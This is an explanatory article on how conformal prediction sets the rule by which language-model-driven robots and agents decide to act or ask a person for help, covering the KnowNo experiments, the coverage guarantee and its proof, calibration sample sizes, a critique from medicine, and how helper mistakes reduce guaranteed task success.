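# What conformal coverage guarantees do and do not promise for agents that ask for help

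## How does an agent use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single best guess with a set of candidate answers and lets the user choose how often, on average, that set will contain the right one. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set it out in a 2005 book. Since 2023, roboticists have used it in help-seeking agents, which use their measured uncertainty to decide whether to act alone or ask a person. Developers of software agents built on language models have taken up the same idea.

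The usual example is a kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction does not specify which bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The language model that plans the robot's next move will still produce a fluent, specific plan. If the robot checked every step with its owner, it would be safe but nearly useless. An engineer could instead have it ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold such as 80%. But a language model's confidence can be a poor guide to how often it is right, so the engineer could not know in advance what failure rate that threshold would produce.

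*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used the two bowls to introduce a system called KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". The team, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, believed it was the first to apply conformal prediction to planning with language models. The designer chooses a success rate, such as 85% of tasks, and a calibration procedure works out how readily the robot must ask for help to reach it. A robot that always asked would reach any target, so the team also aimed to make the robot ask as little as possible.

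### From an instruction to five scored options

KnowNo plans in text, using a prompt that combines an object detector's list of what is on the counter with the user's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The language model then writes four possible next steps. The examples steer it towards steps that differ in meaning, rather than four phrasings of one action. For the microwave task, two of the four would be to put the plastic bowl in and to put the metal bowl in.

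The program then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five, labels them A to E, and asks the same model which one is correct. It reads the probability the model gives each letter as the next piece of text, rather than the letter the model would print. It then rescales the five probabilities so that they add up to one.

The multiple-choice format avoids a bias against long plans. A language model assigns a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces of text, so a long plan tends to score worse than a short one regardless of merit. With multiple choice, the model only has to score a single letter for each option. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", ensures that some letter is always correct. It is the right answer when none of the model's four suggestions fits, and the person then supplies the missing action.

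### Setting the threshold

Next, the program keeps each of the five options whose probability reaches a threshold, and these options form the prediction set. If the set has exactly one option, it is called a singleton, and the robot carries out that option without asking. Otherwise, the robot asks a person, who picks the right option from the set or stops the robot if the right option is not there. The question doesn't have to list the options. In one experiment, where the two remaining options were to put the peanut butter on one plate or on another, the program could ask whether the person likes peanut butter.

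Conformal prediction sets the threshold statistically and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It measures, on tasks with known answers, how low the probability of the right option tends to fall, then sets the threshold low enough to keep that option in the set most of the time. KnowNo uses split conformal prediction, which keeps these tasks separate from the model's training data.

1. Collect N example tasks of the kind the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right option in each. These labelled examples are the calibration set. Ren and colleagues used 400, and the labelling took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several.
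2. For each example, compute a nonconformity score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A score near 0 means that the model put nearly all its probability on the right answer, and a score near 1 means that it put almost none there.
3. Choose ε, the allowed failure rate. This is the fraction of tasks on which the designer accepts that the prediction set will miss the right action. A target of 85% success means ε = 0.15.
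4. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q̂.
5. On a new task, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂.

The model needs no retraining, and steps 1 to 4 happen once, before deployment. If new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks, the prediction set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − ε, because the new task's score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Statisticians call this probability coverage, and more specifically marginal coverage, because it is an average over all tasks, harmless and dangerous, and over possible draws of the calibration set. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, highlights that the size of the prediction set gives KnowNo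 a statistical rule for seeking help, whereas other systems rely on an uncalibrated confidence threshold.

### A worked example

Take a small calibration set of N = 19 tasks and an allowed failure rate of ε = 0.1. Suppose the nineteen scores, in order, are these (the numbers are made up):

0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.39, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.70, 0.88

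Since ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, q̂ is the 18th smallest score, 0.70. An option therefore stays in the prediction set if its probability is at least 0.30. This rule would have excluded the right answer in only one of the nineteen calibration tasks, the one with a score of 0.88.

Now the robot hears "place the bowl in the microwave". Say the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.36 to the metal bowl, and a total of 0.14 to the other three options. Two options reach 0.30, so the robot asks which bowl. If the speaker had said "place the plastic bowl in the microwave", the model might have given 0.91 to the plastic bowl and a total of 0.09 to the other four options. Only one option would have reached 0.30, so the robot would have acted without asking.

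The same nineteen scores show what ε does.

| ε | Position in the list | q̂ | Probability an option needs | "the bowl" | "the plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19th | 0.88 | 0.12 | plastic or metal: asks | plastic: acts |
| 0.10 | 18th | 0.70 | 0.30 | plastic or metal: asks | plastic: acts |
| 0.20 | 16th | 0.52 | 0.48 | plastic: acts | plastic: acts |

The kitchen is the same in all three rows, so the robot stops asking about the bowl at ε = 0.2 only because its designer has accepted more failures. The calculation ignores how bad a mistake would be and uses the same threshold for every task, whether the robot is handling metal near a microwave or fetching an apple.

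Suppose the model had instead assigned 0.74 to the metal bowl and 0.17 to the plastic one. At ε = 0.1, the prediction set would contain only the metal bowl, and the robot would put it in the microwave. This is an unassisted error, a wrong action that the agent takes without asking for help. If the set had contained two wrong options instead, the robot would have asked, and the person could have stopped it. Each set leaves out the correct option and counts as one miss against ε, although only the first leads to a metal bowl in the microwave. The set can also be empty, when no option reaches 0.30. KnowNo asks for help then too, because it acts alone only when the set contains exactly one option.

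### KnowNo's experiments

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo and other methods in simulation. A robot arm had to move blocks and bowls of three colours around a table. Each instruction was vague about either what an object was (a "receptacle" for a bowl), how many objects to move ("a few blocks"), or where to put them (a block "next to" a bowl, when the speaker had a particular side in mind). They set the target at 85% and ran 200 trials for each method in each setting. KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. To do so, it needed help on 18% of tasks with vague object names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

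The most informative comparison is with a method called Simple Set, which uses the same five probabilities but treats them as accurate, adding options from the most probable downwards until the total passes 85%. It did not reach the target consistently, because the model's probabilities did not match how often the options were correct. Another baseline ran the model 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt and counted how often each letter came up. It did well at some settings, with twenty times the computation, but in some scenes the right letter did not come up in any of the 20 runs, so no threshold could recover it. The team also tried prompting the model either to list the options that might be correct or to say whether it was certain. These prompts landed further from the target and give the designer no way to adjust the error rate. On the tasks with vague positions, the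 robot that relied on the model's own list succeeded 35% of the time.

Two further experiments used physical robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, which the prompt only partly revealed. Each trial involved three items and several decisions, so the team calibrated on whole trials instead of single steps. The target was 75%, and they ran 50 trials for each of the two methods that ask for help. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched snacks and drinks, put things in drawers and sorted rubbish into bins, with a target of 85%. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that a conformal method fixes its accuracy in advance, so its performance is measured by the size of its prediction sets. Ren and colleagues similarly tuned Simple Set until its success rate in simulation matched KnowNo's, then compared how much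 help each method needed.

| Experiment | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | none |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | none |

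KnowNo's plans met the target in both cases. In the kitchen, the rate of completed tasks fell short of the target because the calibration covered only the choice of plan, and the robot's physical skills worked only about 86% of the time. The sorting result is also imprecise, since 38 correct plans in 50 trials are about as consistent with a true rate of 65% as with one of 85%.

The robots had to ask for help often. The sorting robot asked at least once in 92% of its trials. In the kitchen, the model's first choice was right on 62% of tasks, so a robot that asked exactly when that choice was wrong would have asked on 38% of them and made no planning mistakes. With KnowNo, the robot asked on 67% and still got 13% wrong. Calibration can set the right threshold for a given target, but it cannot make the model's probabilities better at separating the tasks where help is needed from the rest. The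 help rate was high partly because the team deliberately put a lot of ambiguity into the experiments. When a two-armed robot using KnowNo was given only ambiguous instructions, it asked on 92% of tasks and chose the right plan on 84%.

Ren and colleagues report that conformal prediction reduced human help by 10 to 24% compared with the baselines across their experiments. The largest reductions came in simulation, on the most ambiguous tasks. On the physical robots, the reduction was 14 percentage points (58% against Simple Set's 72%, and 67% against its 81%), or between a sixth and a fifth of Simple Set's questions. The gap was that small only because Simple Set had been tuned by hand. At the nominal 75% target in the sorting task, Simple Set would have asked for help on 87% of steps.

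In one kitchen scene, the robot was told to put "the soda" in "the drawer" when there were a Sprite and a Coke on the counter and two drawers in the kitchen. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot acted without asking, and its choice happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the single option to a bias in the language model towards top drawers, so the robot was right without resolving the ambiguity. The kitchen experiment had seven kinds of instruction, one of which was instructions that could lead to unsafe actions, such as the one about the bowl and the microwave. The 87% is an average over all seven kinds.

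All of these results come from 2023 language models, mainly Google's PaLM 2-L, so the help rates are a poor guide to how much help a current model would need. Meeting the target depends much less on the model, because under this method a worse model mainly leads to more questions. When the team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 instead for the planning part of the kitchen tasks, they found that it favoured the letters D and E over A and B regardless of content. The plans were still right 87% of the time, but the share of tasks that needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

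### The rule in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have kept the act-or-ask rule but changed the underlying model or the kind of help the agent requests. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tuned a small language model with a penalty on prediction sets that hold more than one option. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the agent asked for help on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that asks a question in words when the prediction set holds several options. When the set holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take the controls and correct its movement. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to software in which three language models debated exam questions over several rounds. The system answered alone once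 the prediction set held a single answer and left the remaining questions to a human expert. With thresholds set for 95% coverage in each round, it answered 98.2% of mathematics questions alone and 6.2% of law questions. In the last round, the prediction sets would have flagged 82% of the debaters' unanimous wrong answers, barely better than the roughly 80% flagged by ordinary confidence cut-offs. The advantage of the conformal step over a cut-off is that the designer can state a coverage rate beforehand and the person gets a short list of candidates to choose from.

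## What does the 1 − ε guarantee say, and how many calibration examples does it need?

The coverage rate that a designer can state beforehand rests on a short theorem. Suppose an agent has N calibration tasks with known answers and then meets one new task. If these N + 1 tasks are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, then

P(the prediction set contains the right action) ≥ 1 − ε.

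Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls this result "almost obvious", and the proof is a few lines of counting. The probability is easy to misread because it accounts for randomness in both the task the agent meets and the calibration tasks the designer happened to collect.

### The proof by ranks

Tasks are exchangeable if they come independently from the same source. They are also exchangeable if someone shuffles a log of 401 kitchen requests, uses the first 400 for calibration and treats the last one as the new task. These draws are not independent, because each one removes a request from the log, but every order is equally likely. Most of the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) relies on this property. The tasks may no longer be exchangeable if a robot's owner moves it to a different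 kitchen after calibration.

The robot keeps every option that scores q̂ or less, so the right option is in the set exactly when the new task's nonconformity score is q̂ or less. The robot doesn't need to calculate the task's score, and it can't, because it doesn't know which option is right.

We rank that unseen score with the N calibration scores, from smallest to largest. If the tasks are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the new one is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. The threshold q̂ is the calibration score in position k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉. The new score is at or below q̂ exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(N+1). This is at least 1 − ε because k is (N+1)(1−ε) rounded up. Ties can only raise this probability, because an option that scores exactly q̂ stays in the set.

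In the worked example with nineteen calibration tasks and ε = 0.1, q̂ was the 18th smallest score. The set misses the right option only if the new score ranks 19th or 20th out of the twenty, which has a 2/20 chance.

Without ties, coverage is exactly k/(N+1), so it exceeds the target by less than 1/(N+1). With 400 calibration tasks and ε = 0.15, coverage is 341/401, or about 0.8504, which leaves almost no safety margin above the 0.85 target.

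The proof doesn't depend on the model's quality. If a model's probabilities had nothing to do with which of the five options was right, the robot would still reach 85% coverage, but it would have to keep 4.25 options on average and ask for help on at least four tasks in five. The proof also holds for any distribution of tasks and any number of calibration examples, so statisticians call the method distribution-free and its guarantee finite-sample.

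The guarantee requires the score to treat all N + 1 tasks alike, and an engineer can break this condition without noticing. For example, an engineer might try two prompts on the calibration tasks, keep the better one, and then set the threshold on those same tasks. That prompt won partly because it happened to suit those tasks, so their scores will tend to be lower than the new task's, and the guarantee no longer holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of this problem as an exercise, with two models instead of two prompts. Choosing the prompt on separate examples avoids the problem.

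### Two averages in one number

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, writes marginal coverage as a double average. For a particular task X and a particular calibration set D, there is some probability that the prediction set contains the right action. Averaging it over tasks gives the coverage of one calibrated robot. Averaging again over calibration sets gives the number in the theorem:

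marginal coverage = average over D of [ average over X of P(right action in the set, given X and D) ].

The outer average, over calibration sets, is less familiar. Imagine a thousand designers who each collect their own nineteen tasks from the same source and calibrate a robot at ε = 0.1. Their robots will have coverage of about 90% on average, but some designers will have drawn unusually easy tasks and set the threshold too strictly. About 420 of the robots will have true coverage below 90%, including about 80 with coverage below 80%. The guarantee applies to the average across robots, so an individual designer's robot may fall short of it.

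The inner average includes every request people make of that one robot, so the robot can have 90% coverage overall with near-perfect coverage on one kind of request and poor coverage on another.

### The misreading: 85% for this task

When a robot is calibrated at 85%, the guarantee applies to the whole procedure of drawing a calibration set, drawing a task and building a prediction set, before anyone knows which task will come up. Once the task is known, the relevant probability is the coverage for tasks like it, which could be higher or lower than 85%. So someone who watches the robot pick up the plastic bowl can't conclude from the theorem that this plan has an 85% chance of being right.

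Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found this mistake in published work. Applied researchers sometimes describe split conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, which ignores both averages. The paper cites Banerji and colleagues (2023) and Garcia-Galindo and colleagues (2023) as examples. It compares the mistake to a familiar error about 95% confidence intervals, where people take 95% to be the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. Even researchers often make that error, so there is little reason to expect a robot's owner to avoid the conformal version.

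The mistake is understandable, since the person deciding usually wants to know about the case at hand. Hullman had already raised the problem for medicine in a blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024). Prediction sets look like the lists of possible diagnoses that doctors already work with, so they can easily be read as statements about the patient. In Vovk's example, a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women might have an overall error rate of 5%, which is not the error rate for either group.

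The guarantee implies only a weak bound on coverage in individual situations. Colombo proves that, for any fraction δ, at least 1 − δ of situations have coverage of at least 1 − ε/δ. With ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.5, at least half of situations have coverage of 70% or more. At δ = 0.15 the bound drops to zero, so it guarantees no minimum coverage for the worst 15% of situations. These coverage figures are still averages over calibration sets.

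### Coverage for one fixed calibration set

The average over calibration sets is easier to handle than the average over tasks, because the spread in coverage from one calibration set to another follows a known formula. Vovk worked out what a user can conclude about one calibrated predictor and traced the result to older statistical work on tolerance regions.

To see where the formula comes from, replace each score by its percentile among all the scores that this source of tasks would produce. If there are no ties, the percentiles of random draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. A calibrated robot's coverage is the share of future tasks that score at or below q̂, and that share is simply q̂'s own percentile. So coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of N random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

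coverage ~ Beta(N + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(N+1)ε⌋,

and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Its mean is m = (N+1−l)/(N+1) and its standard deviation is √(m(1−m)/(N+2)). Ties push coverage up, so in that case the formula is a conservative one.

For KnowNo's 400 calibration tasks and ε = 0.15, l is 60. Coverage then follows a Beta(341, 60) distribution, with a mean of 0.850 and a standard deviation of 0.018. With 20 tasks, the distribution is Beta(18, 3), and the standard deviation is 0.075. The table gives the same calculation for other calibration set sizes.

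| Calibration tasks (ε = 0.15) | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.857 | 0.075 | 40% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.851 | 0.035 | 46% | 8% |
| 400 | 0.850 | 0.018 | 48% | under 1% |
| 1,600 | 0.850 | 0.009 | 49% | negligible |

Adding calibration examples makes a shortfall in coverage smaller but no less likely. The spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many examples, while the chance of falling below the target rises towards one half. Because every later task uses the same threshold, a robot with an unlucky calibration set stays below the target until someone calibrates it again.

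These statements need a stronger assumption than the theorem does. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability is enough for a guarantee averaged over calibration sets, but that a guarantee about one calibration set needs tasks drawn independently from the same distribution. Otherwise the calibration scores might not converge to their true distribution, however many there are.

### How KnowNo tightens its threshold

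Ren and colleagues wanted to calibrate only once, but the marginal guarantee strictly requires a fresh calibration set for each new task, so they used the Beta distribution to choose a stricter setting. The designer picks the target ε and δ, the accepted chance of drawing a bad calibration set. KnowNo uses δ = 0.01. The program then searches for a working value, ε̂, at which a calibration set has at most a 1% chance of producing coverage below 1 − ε.

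For 400 tasks and a target of 85%, the working value is about 0.11. The program uses the 357th smallest score as its threshold, instead of the 341st that the ordinary recipe would use. The guarantee is now that, with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, coverage over new tasks is at least 85%. Average coverage rises to about 89%, so the robot keeps more options than an 85% target would need and asks for help more often.

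The exact distribution is worth using here instead of the simpler bound that Vovk also gives and Colombo uses. Under that bound, the chance that coverage falls more than γ below 1 − ε is at most e^(−2Nγ²). With 400 tasks and that chance limited to 1%, γ is 0.076, so a designer using the bound would calibrate at 0.074 instead of the 0.11 from the exact distribution. That would raise average coverage to almost 93% and make the agent ask still more questions, and the only benefit would be easier arithmetic.

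*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) turns the same calculation into a general procedure for binary classifiers. The user chooses a coverage level and a confidence level, and the procedure finds the least strict threshold that satisfies both. Zwart also recommends auditing the finished rule on labelled examples that were not used to set the threshold. The number of misses in the audit follows a binomial distribution, so the user can compute an exact confidence interval for the rule's true miss rate.

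An audit needs to be fairly large because short runs are noisy even when the threshold is good. If true coverage is 85%, the rate observed over 50 tasks has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, nearly three times the variation that comes from calibrating on 400 tasks. If a robot misses 12 of its first 50 tasks, its owner has some reason for concern but no proof that the calibration was bad.

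### The smallest useful calibration set

The theorem holds for any N, but with too few examples it holds only because the prediction set contains every option. If the threshold's position k is N + 1, the calibration set has no kth score, and by convention the threshold is set to infinity. No option is then excluded, so the robot asks about every task. To avoid this, N must be at least 1/ε − 1, which means 6 examples for ε = 0.15, 99 for ε = 0.01 and 9,999 for ε = 0.0001.

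At this minimum, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, and the guarantee still holds only on average. With 99 examples and ε = 0.01, there is a 37% chance that the robot's true coverage is below 99%.

A designer who wants confidence in the one calibration set needs more. If the threshold is the largest of N scores, coverage falls below 1 − ε only when all N calibration scores land in the lowest 1 − ε of the distribution. The probability of that is (1−ε)^N, so the requirement is

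(1−ε)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε).

For ε = 0.01 and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the smallest such N is 459.

| ε | Fewest examples for the average guarantee | Fewest for 99% confidence in one calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 46,050 |

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 tasks. A set of 459 is slightly larger, but sets of 9,999 and 46,050 are about 25 and 115 times as large. An allowed failure rate of one in ten thousand might be reasonable for an action that could start a fire, but few teams would collect that much data for one robot.

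At these minimums, the threshold q̂ is the largest calibration score, so one mislabelled example, or one task on which the model was badly wrong, can push it close to 1. Nearly every option then stays in the prediction set, and the robot asks for help constantly. The guarantee still holds, but the robot is of little use. With 662 examples, a designer can use the second-largest score instead and still have 99% confidence of 99% coverage. In practice, a designer would want many more examples than the minimum, mainly to reduce the number of questions.

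### The critique from medicine

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that the ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists as a 2026 article, argues that coverage can be poor when a hospital calibrates a model on a small dataset. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, but it averages over fresh calibration sets. A hospital would calibrate a model once, or rarely, and then use it on many patients, so it needs good coverage from the set it has. The paper accepts the mathematics but disputes the inference that the any-size guarantee, which advocates often advertise, makes conformal prediction ideal for medicine, where labelled data are scarce.

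They tested this on images of colon tissue, which a model had to classify into nine tissue types. They trained the model on 10,000 images, then calibrated it many times on separate samples of 10, 50 or 200 images, with a target coverage of 90%. Average coverage was above 90% at every sample size, as the theorem requires. But with 10 images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. They report that the shortfall disappeared only at 200 images.

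The experiment illustrates the known Beta distribution of coverage, which gives a 20% chance of coverage below 85% with 10 calibration images, 11% with 50 and between 1% and 2% with 200. The critique is strongest as a warning about how people use the method. A clinician who has heard that calibration set size doesn't matter might calibrate on 10 images and trust the result. Kladny and colleagues warn that this false sense of safety could lead to wrong diagnoses or delayed treatment. To show that unreliable AI advice can cause physical harm, they cite a man who developed bromism, a form of bromide poisoning, after consulting a language model about diet. That case didn't involve conformal prediction, so it supports their general concern about medical AI more than their specific one about this method.

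They recommend using larger calibration sets, relying on the guarantee for a fixed calibration set, and developing methods that make better use of scarce data. They also want reporting standards that make clear to clinicians and regulators what a deployed predictor can and cannot guarantee.

Vovk had already answered this critique in 2012 with a guarantee for a fixed calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues present that guarantee as the reason to prefer a larger calibration set, even though the average guarantee holds at any size. They describe the high-probability version as only slightly more conservative than the ordinary method. KnowNo uses the high-probability version, so the critique doesn't apply to it. It would apply to a designer who calibrated on 20 tasks with the ordinary method and told users that the robot was right 85% of the time.

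Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose a similar fix for engineers in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. They study fast models that stand in for slow simulations, for instance in aircraft design, where data for a particular region of the aircraft may be sparse. At a 90% target with 100 calibration examples, they find that almost half of predictors have true coverage below 90%, and about a tenth fall below 86%. Their method lets the user set a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then finds a threshold that meets both, which makes the prediction intervals wider. They suggest that users who find the intervals too wide lower either the minimum coverage or the confidence, judging case by case whether that is acceptable.

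Kladny and colleagues consider the fixed-set guarantee informative only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for moderate sizes. With 200 examples and a 90% target, a user can be 95% confident that coverage is at least about 86%, which many people would find useful. They are right about very small sets. With 10 examples, even setting the threshold at the largest score guarantees only 74% coverage at 95% confidence. Anyone who wants 90% at that confidence needs at least 29 examples, or must accept a prediction set that contains everything. Small calibration sets can be a problem in robotics as well as in medicine. A robotics team can collect a few hundred ordinary kitchen tasks, as KnowNo's did, but if the designer wants a separate guarantee for each kind of task, only the examples of that kind count towards N.

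## What else must be true before coverage becomes task success?

Coverage is how often the right option is on the robot's list, but the robot's owner cares whether it completes the task. Calibration examples, however many the designer collects, can only measure coverage. Ren and colleagues connect coverage to task completion in Proposition 1. If the robot follows the act-or-ask rule, then with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, it completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks from the same source.

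The proof considers what happens when the right option is in the set. If it is the only option, the robot carries it out. If there are others, the helper picks it out. The task succeeds either way, so the robot fails only when the set misses the right option, which happens on at most ε of tasks. The argument relies on premises that calibration doesn't supply:

- The text describing the scene to the language model is correct and complete.
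- The helper always picks the right option when it is in the set, and stops the robot when it isn't.
- The robot can carry out the plan.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge all of these limitations. They assumed in their experiments that the helper never makes mistakes, and they designed some tasks around the weaknesses of the robot's vision. In the food-sorting experiment, the object detector often had trouble telling dark toy foods apart, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the team avoided using such pairs in the same trial.

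If a home robot's detector missed the metal bowl, it would describe a counter with only one bowl, and the robot would have no reason to ask which one to use. Calibration can account for such errors if the calibration prompts come from the same detector and the person labelling them looks at the real counter. If the labeller sees only the text, the label will repeat the detector's mistake, and measured coverage will be higher than true coverage.

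### Tasks with several right answers

Proposition 1 assumes that each task has one right option. Often there are several, as when someone asks for a soda and would accept either a Coke or a Sprite. For these tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option that the model gives the highest probability. The prediction set then contains that option on at least 1 − ε of tasks, and the helper can pick any acceptable option from the set.

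If the task also takes several steps, the proof further assumes that the helper picks the acceptable option the model ranks highest, a premise stated only in an appendix. Suppose a robot has to pick up three blocks in any order. The valid orders form a tree, and calibration follows a single branch, taking the highest-ranked acceptable option at each step. If the model ranks the blue block above the yellow one but the helper starts with yellow, the robot follows a different branch, where the guarantee no longer applies.

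KnowNo's remedy is to show the options in ranked order and ask the helper to choose the first acceptable one. This is an odd request if the helper would accept either drink but prefers the Sprite. KnowNo can also ask a plain-language question instead of listing the options, but then the helper would not see the ranking.

### From 87% to 76% in the kitchen

In the kitchen experiment, the plans were right on 87% of tasks but the robot completed only 76%, because its low-level actions worked about 86% of the time. If those failures were unrelated to the planning errors, the completion rate would be about 0.87 × 0.86, or 75%, close to the observed 76%.

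The gap was much smaller in the sorting experiment, where picking and placing failed only once in KnowNo's 50 trials. The objects were easier to handle, partly because the team put clear tape on some of them, such as the donut and the waffle, to help the suction gripper hold them.

A designer could try to make up for unreliable actions with stricter calibration, though this would not make the kitchen robot any better at opening drawers. To complete 85% of tasks with actions that work 86% of the time, the robot would need the right plan for 98.8% of tasks, so the allowed failure rate would be about 1.2%. That is close to the strictest setting that 400 calibration tasks can support with 99% confidence. The threshold would be the largest calibration score, so the robot would probably ask about most tasks.

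### Failures that a person can stop

When a prediction set misses the right option, a helper can still stop the robot if it asks, but not if it acts alone. Let s be the share of tasks with a stoppable miss and u the share with an unassisted error. The guarantee limits only their sum:

s + u ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.15, one robot might leave 15 of every hundred requests undone, while another might do the wrong thing in 15 of them. Both would meet the 85% target, and we can learn how many failures are of each kind only by measuring. KnowNo's 87% figure for correct plans doesn't separate the two kinds.

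A stoppable miss is stopped only if the helper rejects every option. If the helper sees two wrong options and picks one, the agent takes a wrong action instead of leaving the task undone. The failure rate stays the same, because the task already counted as a miss under the guarantee, but the wrong action may do harm, such as putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

### A helper who makes mistakes

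Helper mistakes do raise the failure rate when the right option was in the set. Let r be the help rate, the share of tasks on which the robot asks, and let h be the share of those requests that the helper answers wrongly. Assume for now that the robot carries out every plan successfully. A task can then fail because the set misses the right option, which has probability at most ε. It can also fail because the robot asks, the right option is there, and the helper chooses something else, which has probability at most h·r. Adding the two gives

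failure rate ≤ ε + h·r.

The bound holds even if the helper tends to be wrong on the same tasks as the model. For the kitchen robot, with r = 0.67 and a helper who is wrong on one request in twenty, the bound is 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.67 = 0.1835, so the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to just under 82%. The table gives the same calculation for three help rates that Ren and colleagues measured at an 85% target.

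| Help rate | h = 1% | h = 5% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (simulation, vague object names) | 84.8% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| 67% (kitchen, PaLM 2-L) | 84.3% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| 86% (kitchen, GPT-3.5) | 84.1% | 80.7% | 76.4% |

When the helper can make mistakes, each extra question adds a chance of error, so a worse language model, which asks more questions, lowers the guaranteed success rate. Switching from PaLM 2-L to GPT-3.5 reduces that rate by about one percentage point at h = 5% and about two at h = 10%.

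A designer can lower ε to compensate, but the robot will then ask for help more often, and a robot that always asks will fail as often as its helper does. If h is the helper's error rate, cutting ε by one percentage point improves the bound only if the help rate rises by less than 1/h points. That limit is 20 points for a helper who is wrong 5% of the time and 10 points for one who is wrong 10% of the time.

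Execution failures lower the success rate further. If the kitchen robot's actions work 86% of the time regardless of the plan, a guaranteed 82% rate of correct plans becomes a rate of about 70% for completed tasks.

### How people use prediction sets

The value of h depends on how people use a list of candidates. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial on three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, judging the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw conformal sets with the same coverage as the top three. People who saw conformal sets were more accurate than either other group on all three tasks.

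Even with these gains, people often miss the right answer when it is in the set. On the Reddit comments, the conformal sets contained the right emotion about 92% of the time, but participants who saw them were right only 59% of the time. So on at least about a third of the comments, the right answer was in the set and the participant chose something else. The model's first choice was right 67% of the time, so on average people with prediction sets did worse than the model alone.

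A third would be far too high an estimate of h for the microwave task, because the robot's owner knows which bowl they meant. Participants in the experiment had to guess which emotion other people had assigned to a stranger's comment. Their results are a better guide to requests where the helper needs knowledge or judgement, such as a software agent asking a reviewer which of three diagnoses fits a record.

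The trial also found that even unaided participants did worse on items for which the model would have produced a larger set. An agent asks for help with those same items, so a helper's error rate on ordinary tasks will tend to understate h. Conformal sets improved accuracy most when they contained a single answer. A help-seeking agent never shows single-answer sets to anyone, so its helper would miss much of the benefit the trial measured.

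A follow-up, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), examined whether prediction sets help equally across groups. The researchers recruited 600 people to identify occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. The groups were the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, divided by age or gender. One version of the sets had 90% coverage overall, and another had 90% within each group.

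Equalising coverage made the benefit of prediction sets less equal between groups. With ordinary sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 34% for photographs of younger people and 8% for photographs of older people, compared with working unaided. With equalised coverage, they rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people. The two estimates for older people are imprecise and not statistically significant, but the benefit became less equal on all three tasks.

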